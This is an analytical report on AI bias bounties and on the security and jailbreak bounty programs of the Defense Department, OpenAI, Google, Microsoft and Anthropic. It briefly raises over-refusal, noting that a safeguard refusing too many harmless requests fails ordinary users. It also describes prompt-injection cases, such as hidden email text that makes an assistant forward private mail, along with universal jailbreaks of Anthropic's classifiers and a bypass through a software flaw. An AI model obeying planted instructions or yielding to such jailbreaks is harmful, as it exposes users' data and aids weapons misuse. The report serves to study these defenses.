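The Defense Department's contest was closer to the 2020 proposal. It ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Kucenko and colleagues say it lasted a month and a half, so the organizers may have extended it. Entrants chatted with an open-source large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and looked for answers that favored or discriminated against people because of their age, gender, sexual orientation or another legally protected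 characteristic. The bias had to be relevant to the department's work.

Anyone in the United States could enter. According to the announcement, reproduced in MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty*, entrants would not need to code. The department supplied the money, while Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI scored the entries. DefenseScoop lists a third partner, BiasBounty.AI.

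First prize was $9,000, second $5,000 and third $2,000. Everyone who got through a qualifying stage received $250, which partly addresses the complaint that most entrants in Twitter's bounty had gone unpaid. The three main prizes left $8,000 of the $24,000 pool, enough for 32 of these payments.

The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" That assumption could do much more harm in software that drafts performance reviews than in a chat window. In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a post on the securingdev blog, Hoodlet called the contest the first AI bias bounty ever. Twitter had held one two and a half years earlier, but evidently it was not widely known, even among people who entered such contests.

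The public learned little else. The organizers had published a brief with the scoring rubric, but Kucenko and colleagues could not get access to it or establish whether entrants were free to publish what they found. The department said it might use the results for research, best practices and policy recommendations. It also said a second contest would "soon follow," but the survey had found no trace of one by November 2024.

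The contest tested an open-source model, and nothing suggests that the department was using it in its work. Officials could learn from the results what kinds of bias to expect from chatbots in general, but not whether any particular military system was unfair.

Bugcrowd turned the experience into a commercial service the same year. My Startup World's *Bugcrowd launches AI Bias Assessment offering for LLM apps* quotes Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, calling its work for the department "a crucial proving ground." The customer chooses the scope, duration and reward structure with advice from Bugcrowd. Testers whom Bugcrowd has vetted then look for bias in the customer's language model. Bugcrowd checks each finding, ranks its severity and pays more for worse problems.

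Of the four, this is the closest to the 2020 recommendation, at least in design, because it pays outsiders for valid findings about a real organization's own system. But ordinary users cannot take part, and unless customers publish the results, the public cannot know which companies have bought the service or what the testers found.

### Checking claims of bias automatically

All of these contests needed someone to judge the entries. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed a way to automate much of that work. The method applies to models that make predictions with a known right answer, such as whether a person has a job. It treats bias as avoidable error, meaning that the model makes more mistakes about some group than it has to.

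An entrant submits a rule that picks out a subgroup, such as women over 60, and a replacement model meant to make fewer mistakes about that subgroup than the existing model. The organizer tests both on held-out data, which are records set aside for checking. If the replacement does make fewer mistakes, the updated system uses it for everyone in the subgroup and the old model for everyone else.

Entrants must name a group because the organizer could not tell whether a handful of bad predictions reflected a pattern or a few unlucky cases the entrant had picked out. They must also submit a working replacement to prove that improvement is possible for that group. Otherwise, they could name a group with a high error rate that nobody can reduce, such as blurry photographs.

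The gain in overall accuracy is simple to work out:

**reduction in total error = subgroup's share of the data × reduction in the subgroup's error**

Suppose a model is wrong about 1,500 of 10,000 people, an error rate of 15 percent. In one subgroup of 1,000 people, it gets 300 wrong. An entrant submits a replacement that gets only 200 of them wrong, which cuts the subgroup's error rate from 30 to 20 percent and total mistakes to 1,400. The subgroup is 10 percent of the total and its error rate fell by 10 percentage points, so the total error rate falls by one percentage point (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01), to 14 percent.

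Subgroups can overlap, so a fix for young people might undo an earlier fix for women. After each update, the algorithm checks whether an earlier version of the system did better for any subgroup already on the list. If one did better by a large enough margin, the algorithm restores that version for members of that subgroup. Groups that benefit from a fix therefore keep the benefit, apart from small statistical errors.

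The same arithmetic limits how much the organizer can owe. Error cannot fall below zero, so a model that starts at 15 percent can improve by at most 15 percentage points. If every accepted fix removes at least half a point, the organizer can accept at most 30 fixes. At $1,000 per percentage point, the fix above earns $1,000 and the whole program costs at most $15,000, however many people enter. An ordinary bug bounty has no such limit, because nobody knows how many bugs a product contains.

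Entrants could submit thousands of guesses and gradually learn the quirks of the held-out data from the replies. To prevent this, the framework reveals only whether it has accepted a submission, and the limit on acceptances keeps the total information small. The amount of held-out data needed therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions. However, it grows extremely fast as the minimum gain, here half a point, gets smaller.

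Globus-Harris and colleagues give a worst-case formula that requires at least 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³ held-out records, where U is the number of submissions, δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong decision, and ε is the smallest gain that the checker must never miss. For 1,000 submissions, a 5 percent chance of error and a gain of one percentage point, this comes to about 690 million records. More sophisticated techniques, which they mention but omit for simplicity, would reduce the figure roughly tenfold. Such formulas usually greatly overestimate the number of records needed, and a real program could probably manage with far fewer. Still, the largest dataset in their experiments had fewer than 200,000 records, far short of what the formal guarantee requires in this example.

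These rules put small groups at a disadvantage. With the settings above, a fix must reduce measured total error by at least 0.75 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the data, the group's own error rate would have to fall by 75 points. A group smaller than 0.75 percent could never qualify, even if the replacement model made no mistakes. Costanza-Chock had criticized Twitter's rubric for favoring harms to large groups, and the problem is worse here. An organizer could lower the minimum, but halving it would require eight times as much held-out data. The paper acknowledges that some cutoff of this kind is unavoidable because small samples give less certainty.

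The method misses other kinds of bias. If the people who collected the data missed part of a population, or recruited unrepresentative members of it, the held-out records will have the same flaw and the test will not reveal it. If the data lack the information needed to make good predictions about a group, no entrant can submit a better model. If error for that group stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that at least suggests someone should collect better data.

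The method also treats the recorded answers as correct, so a hiring model that copies a company's past decisions will look accurate even if those decisions were sexist. The method has no obvious use for a chatbot that describes officers as men by default, because an open-ended conversation has no recorded correct answers to compare against.

The researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania, using American census data. They left out the protections against learning from the held-out data, so the results are only suggestive. One of the best teams reduced total error from 27.96 to 16.68 percent in 15 steps. The first two steps replaced the model for men and then for women, covering everyone in the data, and produced 97 percent of the improvement, so the starting model was evidently poor. The other 13 steps, which dealt with groups such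 as retired people and real estate agents, reduced error by 0.3 percentage points in total, so none of them would have earned a bounty under a half-point minimum.

More encouragingly, the most successful teams combined human hunches with automated searches and did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. This supports inviting people to take part, though it comes from informal observation of one class. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) later tested the framework as a form of crowdsourced machine learning, where participants specialize in different parts of a problem. They suggest that it could give a role to a novice who understands a particular fairness concern. Realistically, an organizer would need to provide tools that turn the novice's examples into a subgroup rule and a replacement model, as the 2022 paper had proposed.

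### The case for community-owned bounties

The framework leaves it entirely to the organizer to decide what counts as an error. In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) see control over such decisions as the main problem with bias bounties. Some of them had taken part in Twitter's contest and thought that its rubric missed common harms to queer people. Two of the contest's organizers co-wrote the paper. In 2022 their group, Queer in AI, held a workshop at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, where nine teams of about three to five people criticized and redesigned bias bounties.

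Six of the nine teams discussed the risks of taking part. Someone who reports that a system mistreats gay users may reveal that they are gay, which is dangerous in some places. Participants also have to read a lot of abuse aimed at people like themselves. The security programs that bias bounties grew out of had little reason to address these risks. One team suggested allowing anonymous reports and giving participants a training kit on protecting their personal information.

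Seven teams worried about systems that force people into categories or keep using an old label after a person's identity has changed. Some participants objected in particular to companies guessing a user's gender. The Bias Buccaneers contest asked entrants to build a model that does something very similar with faces. Such a bounty could reward work that the people it is supposed to help do not want done.

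Participants also pointed out that a bounty begins after someone has built the system. It can lead to repairs, but it doesn't allow for the conclusion that a company should not use AI for a task at all. One team raised this problem about hiring. Another wanted the affected community to be able to veto a system.

Dennler and colleagues concluded from these discussions that communities should own bias bounties, and that bounties cannot be effective otherwise. One team said, "we don't want random tech companies to have ownership of this." A community organization would run the contest, choose the rubric and decide whether a bounty made sense. Companies could still offer access and prize money.

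The argument about incentives is good, since a company that pays for reports about its own product has reasons to define harm narrowly, and queer users are a small share of most companies' customers. But the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives in the material the researchers analyzed. The paper acknowledges that the participants were all conference attendees with technical knowledge, and people without those advantages might want something else. Twitter owned its contest, and entrants still found harms that its staff had missed. Company ownership seems to be less of an obstacle to finding bias than to deciding what to do about it.

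Community ownership also raises practical difficulties, several of which Dennler and colleagues discuss. The most immediate is funding. Marginalized groups usually have less money than technology companies, and the foundations and governments that give grants have their own goals. Dennler and colleagues propose treating the work as mutual aid, which people do because it helps their community. That might sustain a small group of committed volunteers, but it gives up much of the purpose of a bounty, which is to attract participants by paying them.

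Without the company's cooperation, a community group can test only what the public can reach, and the company may detect the testing and block it. Even if a test finds a problem, only the company can change its system to fix it. Kucenko and colleagues, including Dennler, were more cautious in their survey. They noted that organizations might see even shared design of a bounty as an extra burden, and proposed case studies to find out whether the two sides could work together.

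Members of a community may also disagree about what counts as harm. One team at the workshop noted that some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to a familiar category, while others find gender categories themselves oppressive. Whoever wrote the rubric for a community-owned bounty would have to decide whether a system that asks for a user's gender is causing harm, and some members would disagree with the decision.

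## OpenAI's and Google's security bounties, which excluded model behavior

OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023, and Google extended one of its bounties to AI products that October. Unlike the bias contests, both programs ran year-round and covered widely used products. Both companies paid for security flaws but not for jailbreaks, false answers or most other problems with their models' output. OpenAI said it excluded such problems because they are not separate bugs that engineers can simply fix.

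### OpenAI's program

On April 11, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty program that paid from $200 for a low-severity flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Bugcrowd, the platform that later scored the Defense Department's bias contest, handled the reports and payments. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the program covered ChatGPT, the API that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's accounts with outside suppliers. Most flaws could earn no more than $6,500. The program excluded attacks that relied on stolen passwords or tricking people.

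The content of prompts and responses was also out of scope, unless it had a further security effect on a covered service that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd listed examples such as "Getting the model to say bad things to you," as well as getting a model to explain how to do bad things, write malicious code, or pretend to reveal secrets. OpenAI printed "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." above and below this passage.

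OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. It asked people to report these issues without payment through a feedback form on its website, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

OpenAI still extended its safe harbor to people who study model behavior, and said that in very limited cases it might reward academic research on model safety. Researchers therefore had permission to look for serious jailbreaks, but someone who found one would have had to write a research paper to have any chance of payment.

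TechTarget reported at the launch that OpenAI also barred finders from disclosing the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, called this "shortsighted." She argued that the best researchers will not give up their right to publish in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix. The rules on Bugcrowd require finders to wait for OpenAI's permission before publishing, which the company aims to give within 90 days of a report but can withhold for longer.

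### Growth and pay

Fortune (2023) reported 14 accepted flaws in the first days of OpenAI's program, with an average payment of $1,287.50. Most awards were between $200 and $300, but one of $6,500 raised the average. OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It rewarded almost as many submissions in the program's third year as in the first two combined.

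OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) raised the maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. The increase had little visible effect on ordinary awards. In spring 2026, DIGIT reported an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months, not much more than Sophos' long-run average of about $450.

In November 2026, the midpoints of OpenAI's ordinary reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base award of up to $30,000. The base award for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can lift the total to about $172,000.

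Three bonuses multiply the base award. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third depends on the finder's place in a five-tier loyalty scheme. OpenAI's example total of $171,925 implies that the top tier is worth another 1.15:

**$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925**

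In OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, the same multipliers raise $30,000 to about $51,577. Such a flaw would previously have earned $6,500. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that these are illustrations, not sums OpenAI has paid. Punto Informatico describes the old rates as rather low compared with competitors' rates, and cites the security firm Parameter Labs, which received $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats.

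The increase applied to security flaws, so it widened the gap between them and model behavior. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had opened a separate safety bounty for some AI-specific risks, but that program excluded jailbreaks too.

### Google's criteria of 2023

Google added AI products to its abuse program, which pays people for showing how someone could misuse a product feature to cause damage. Google (2023) published the criteria on October 26, 2023, as part of voluntary commitments it and other companies made at the White House in July.

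The criteria focus on attacks that have a victim. One of the most important is prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows the attacker's instructions. Google also wanted to protect its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

| Category | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
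| Prompt attacks | Hidden injections that change a victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects other users; extracting a product's hidden instructions if they contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks and false answers in a person's own session |
| Training data extraction | Recovering sensitive, non-public items | Recovering public or harmless items |
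| Manipulating models | Planting a secret trigger in a model, or corrupting its training data, if the output then changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably fool a security control in a way an attacker could exploit | Wrong outputs with no plausible route to harm |
| Model theft | Extracting the exact design or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or models that are not confidential |

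Google also ruled out harmful answers that a person could already find online, and referred complaints about copyright to a separate reporting channel.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* based payment on how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do, with three levels for each. An attack rated high on both earned up to $13,337, while one rated low on both earned only public credit.

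In the first year, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI and paid over $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties, which suggests that the AI reports were about as useful as ordinary security reports. But the criteria excluded jailbreaks, so the rate doesn't measure how useful paid reports about model behavior would have been.

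Google has paid far more per report at its invitation-only live hacking events than through its standing program. By March 2025, it had paid about $55,000 for some 150 reports to the standing program, or around $370 each (Google, 2025). At one live event on language models, it paid $87,000 for 35 reports, about $2,500 each. At another in Tokyo the next month, it paid more than $400,000 for over 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The invited researchers probably found more serious flaws than the public did.

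### Google's separate AI program

In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bounty program. Two of its security managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted the scope of the earlier rewards "wasn't always clear," according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Under the new rules, a flaw belongs in the AI program if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to it.

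SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the kinds of attack that qualify:

- changing a victim's account or data
- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- stealing a model's parameters, another word for its weights
- lastingly manipulating the AI environment that a victim works in
- using features on Google's servers without authorization
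- putting a service out of action persistently
- placing convincing phishing content on Google's own sites, where it persists and reaches other users

The pay depends on the attack and the product. Google sorts its products into three tiers: flagship (including Search, the Gemini apps and Gmail), standard (such as its coding assistant Jules) and other. It pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For attacks that leak sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in other products. With bonuses for report quality, one flaw can earn up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

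When Google announced the program, it said it had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws in the previous two years. That seems inconsistent with its other figures, since it paid more than $400,000 through the Tokyo event and another $142,000 through the earlier event and standing program. Google may have counted some event rewards separately. For 2025, heise online's *Google* reports $890,000 for AI flaws, about 5 percent of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its bounties.

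Jailbreaks remained out of scope, as did alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine report that prompt injections were excluded too. However, Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reproduces one of Google's examples of a payable flaw, a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. The exclusion evidently covers injections that only change what a model writes.

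Google said a bounty was the wrong format for content problems because its program was for reports of security flaws and abuse. The company asked people to report content problems through the feedback tools in its products and to include the model, the context and other technical details.

Google had given a fuller explanation a year earlier, in a post on the program's first year that listed three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Second, Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Third, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so blocking them all may be impossible.

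In the same post, Google acknowledged that researchers kept asking it to include jailbreaks. It promised grants for selected researchers to study them, partly to learn how to rate their impact and recognize duplicates. Google's publication rules were also looser than OpenAI's. It required reasonable notice before finders published but did not try to control what they published.

### Three sample reports

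Three hypothetical reports show where the two companies drew the line.

In one case, an attacker sends a victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim asks an AI assistant to summarize the inbox, the assistant follows the instructions and forwards private mail to the attacker. In a second, a user gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions it should refuse to give. In a third, an assistant that ranks job applicants puts women below equally qualified men.

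| Report | OpenAI's security bounty | Google's AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Injection that leaks mail | Probably payable, because the leak is a security effect that OpenAI can verify | Payable, up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| Jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions | Unpaid; feedback form | Unpaid; feedback tool in the product |
| Hiring assistant that ranks women lower | Unpaid; feedback form | Almost certainly unpaid; feedback tool in the product |

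The mail leak fit Google's 2023 criteria less clearly than it fits the current rules. Those criteria mentioned injections that change a victim's account, but an attacker can read someone's mail without changing anything. However, Google could also pay for any flaw that clearly met its general standard for a security or abuse problem. One report from its live event on language models described using prompt injection to steal data from Bard, then its chatbot. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty removed most of the doubt at that company by explicitly covering such attacks.

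A jailbreak did not qualify for a security bounty from OpenAI or Google, no matter how dangerous the instructions it produced. Google's 2023 criteria gave a further reason to reject it if the same information was already online.

Both companies would treat the hiring assistant's unfair ranking of women as a problem with the model's output, and the lack of an attacker counts against a report of it, as it does under HackerOne's definition of a vulnerability. If a male applicant instead hid text in his résumé telling the assistant to put him first, that would be a prompt injection into a tool whose output decides something that directly affects other people, and Google's 2023 criteria covered such attacks. A woman could lose the job in either case, but only the report involving an attacker would have a good chance of earning a bounty, even though the assistant could treat far more women unfairly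 without one.

### Testing the "not discrete bugs" argument

An ordinary bounty works best when the company can reproduce a flaw, tell it apart from other flaws and fix it. OpenAI argues that model flaws do not meet these conditions. Some clearly don't, but others come much closer to meeting them than OpenAI suggests.

Google sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models answer differently, the same model can change as the company adjusts it, and one input can produce different outputs even under identical conditions. If an attempt failed, Google's staff could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the problem appeared only once in a hundred tries.

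Flaws that appear only intermittently take more work to confirm, but repeated testing can often reproduce them. If a flaw appears with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a flaw that appears once in a hundred tries, ten tries give a chance of about 10 percent, and 299 tries give about 95 percent. Running that many tries is tedious by hand but easy with a script, provided the company still has the same version of the model and knows the settings and the earlier conversation. The details that Google wants in its feedback tools would help recreate these conditions.

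A company can also set a minimum success rate. OpenAI's safety bounty requires certain prompt injections to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that meets this threshold has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so staff can quickly reject most weak reports.

Detecting bias usually takes a larger test. A tester could give the hiring assistant 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name. An unbiased assistant would rank the man first in about 500 pairs. If it ranked the man first in 560, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in 5,000. Twitter's researchers used a similar approach on the cropping tool. The company could check the result by repeating the experiment, even though no individual answer is a bug.

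A stronger objection is that flaws in a model can be harder to tell apart than flaws in code. Two security reports that point to the same faulty line of code are clearly duplicates, but two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and the company may not know which. If it pays for every new wording, people can sell it the same weakness many times. If it treats all jailbreaks as one flaw, it pays only the first finder, and nobody else has a reason to look.

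Google's abuse program already distinguished between methods of abuse and individual cases. Under its rules, a technique for posting large numbers of fake reviews on Google Maps without detection could earn a reward, but a report of one business with fake reviews could not. The panel could also give a single reward for several closely related reports. Google could have applied the same distinction to its chatbots by paying for methods that reliably defeat their safeguards rather than for each bad answer. Judging which methods were new would still have required expertise and some arbitrary decisions.

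A company can avoid some of these decisions by defining in advance the result it will pay for. In July 2026, OpenAI offered $50,000 in a private program for a universal jailbreak (one method that works across many forbidden requests) that defeated a predefined biology test (OpenAI, 2026). That is more than the base award for a typical critical flaw in ChatGPT.

False answers are much harder to limit. Each one may be easy to reproduce and even to correct, but a model can produce any number of them, and most do little harm. A bounty for every factual error would be very expensive and would mostly collect trivial mistakes, so the companies were right to prefer a feedback form for these.

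OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique flaw that led to a change in code or configuration. Problems with model behavior often can't be fixed that simply, because a developer can train a model to refuse one jailbreak and still leave it open to many variations.

Prompt injection has much the same weakness, since an attacker can word planted instructions in countless ways. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and bias among the AI vulnerabilities that are often hard to classify, report and remedy. Yet Google pays for reports of injections that harm someone's account. One likely reason is that engineers can limit the damage with ordinary software, for example by requiring the user's approval before an assistant sends mail. Jailbreaks are harder to contain this way because the model's output is itself harmful,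 though a filter can catch some of it.

Google had also paid before for reports of problems that had no complete fix. According to its abuse rules, such risks are often inherent in a feature, which usually needs protection against large-scale misuse, and removing the feature is often the wrong answer. The hiring assistant's developer also had partial remedies. It could stop using the assistant to rank people, or it could hide applicants' names, although other details in a résumé might still reveal their sex. Twitter dealt with its cropping tool by withdrawing it. According to the 2020 proposal, accurate information about a flaw can be worth paying for even when nobody can repair it.

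Google's point about a user's own session concerns who gets hurt, which has little to do with whether flaws are discrete. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, the likely victims are other people, who may never have used the product. Security teams mainly look for damage to their customers' accounts and data, so they are not well placed to assess this kind of harm. That is a good reason to have different people judge the reports, but a weak reason never to pay for them.

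The argument is a sound reason not to add all model behavior to a bounty that pays the first finder of each bug, but it does not justify excluding every jailbreak and every well-measured case of bias from all kinds of bounties.

### Microsoft's Copilot rules

Microsoft has drawn much the same line for Copilot, its AI assistant. In August 2023, it added three AI categories to the scale its security staff use to rate flaws (Microsoft, 2023). One, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without altering the model. The bounty rules are narrower than this category, which might seem to include jailbreaks.

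In 2025 the Copilot bounty paid from $250 to $30,000, according to Techzine. Microsoft also began paying up to $5,000 for moderate-severity flaws, which had previously earned nothing. As of May 2026, Microsoft excluded prompt injections that have no security effect on anyone except the attacker, attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions, and problems with content. Under these rules, the injection that leaks mail would qualify, but the jailbreak would not, and the biased hiring assistant probably would not either, because its flaw is in the model's output.

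Microsoft accepts reports about content through its security team's portal, under the label "AI derived harm." The bounty doesn't pay for these reports, but they at least reach people whose job is to assess reports from outside researchers. For vulnerabilities in the OpenAI model that Copilot uses, Microsoft tells finders to report directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's security bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks either, and its rules direct finders to the feedback form.

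## Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has offered outsiders rewards for universal jailbreaks since August 2024. The security bounties at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft exclude this kind of finding. The maximum reward was $15,000 at first and had risen to $35,000 by March 2026. Anthropic keeps this program separate from its ordinary security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks as its competitors' bounties do. Its security policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers out of scope, and asks people to email reports of them instead.

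Google had objected that it could not easily assess the impact of a jailbreak or tell one from another. Anthropic reduced both problems by deciding in advance what a successful attack must achieve. Testers receive a list of forbidden questions, and Anthropic pays the most for a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them.

### What testers attack

Anthropic started with an invitation-only program on HackerOne that paid for reports of safety problems in models it had already released. In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an additional program to test a safeguard the company had not yet released. The new program covered high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The advantage over an ordinary bounty is that the company can fix a flaw before criminals have a chance to use it.

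Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It uses two classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories, here permitted and forbidden. One checks what the user writes. The other estimates, after each token (a short piece of text) in the model's answer, whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's post about the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

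The program focuses on universal jailbreaks because of how Anthropic expects people to misuse a model. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need help with many separate steps. According to Sharma and colleagues, this person would need specific answers to most of their questions, and the answers would have to be reliable because a non-expert can't check them. A universal jailbreak would provide these answers, while a jailbreak that works on one question might help with only one step. The argument is weaker for a trained chemist who is missing only one step.

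### The invited test and the public demonstration

Anthropic ran two large tests of early versions of the classifiers. It invited outsiders to the first and opened the second to the public for a week.

| | Invited test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | February 3 to 10, 2025 |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
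| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 by Anthropic's count |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the invited test, pay depended on how many questions a participant got the model to answer. The researchers judged each answer against what the same model would write without safeguards. No report answered all ten questions with even half that much detail. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their estimates averaged 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, so "over 3,000" is a cautious figure.

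One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers did not count it because they traced it to a mistake in the software around the classifier, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text. The bounty found a weakness in the system that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

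The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A model that refused every request would also survive a jailbreak bounty, so surviving one means little unless the company also reports how often the safeguard blocks legitimate users. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate fell from 86 percent without classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7 percent. A fixed set of attacks does not adapt to the defense as a person does, so this test could not replace another round of human testing.

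The public demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic initially offered no money, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh.

Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team, found the universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was borderline because it needed significant changes for some questions. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana got through all the questions, but their methods did not qualify as universal. Anthropic had advertised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 in total, rewarding the team and the other three entrants.

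Participants held more than 300,000 chats during the week. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the count of 339 participants includes only those who got past the first question, so the number of people who tried is uncertain.

In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Asanova praised the "high return on investment" of such collaboration. The return was high for Anthropic, which paid about $15 for each hour of work. Most participants earned nothing, as in Twitter's contest.

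Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a real product it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defenses. But a real attacker can keep trying for much longer than a week.

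### Using a bounty as evidence for a safety commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, gave it a particular reason to measure how hard its safeguards were to break. The policy requires stronger protections as the company's models become more capable. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections apply once a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic must then take measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

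In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for its latest model, Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards report of that month used the bounties as part of the case that it had met the ASL-3 standard. The argument has four steps:

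1. A non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make one of the weapons that most concern Anthropic.
2. To get them from a guarded model, this person would probably need a universal jailbreak.
3. Universal jailbreaks are now difficult to find.
4. If someone finds one anyway, Anthropic can detect it and respond quickly.

The bounties mainly support the third step. The four successful entrants in the public demonstration spent an average of 50 hours each, and none needed less than 33. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last. Their answers also contained less information than the unguarded model's, earning about 69 percent as many points for technical detail over the eight questions. That score may understate what the jailbreaks could do, since participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On the second question, their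 answers scored higher than the unguarded model's.

The bounty also contributes to the fourth step. Anthropic uses separate monitoring software to look for jailbreaks, and it can check whether this software detects the testers who get through. Anthropic expected to adjust its classifiers within one to ten days in many cases, and to need weeks or months for more fundamental weaknesses. It reported that the bounty and its other testing had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks," and that it had a remedy for each. It did not give the number in the public version, which leaves out some sensitive material.

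This kind of bounty can't test the first step, which comes from consulting weapons experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help would be enough.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifiers in its product might be easier to break than the earlier ones behind the published results, because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests. It had tested versions close to release as well, but published much less about those results.

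The 2020 proposal called for bounties to test claims that outsiders could disprove. Anthropic claimed only to have placed significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm. It said that a precise target was not feasible and that demanding perfect safeguards would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. That is a sensible view of security, but it means a successful jailbreak does not disprove Anthropic's claim. The bounty would be better evidence if Anthropic had said in advance how many hours of skilled work its safeguards should withstand.

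### What a null result shows

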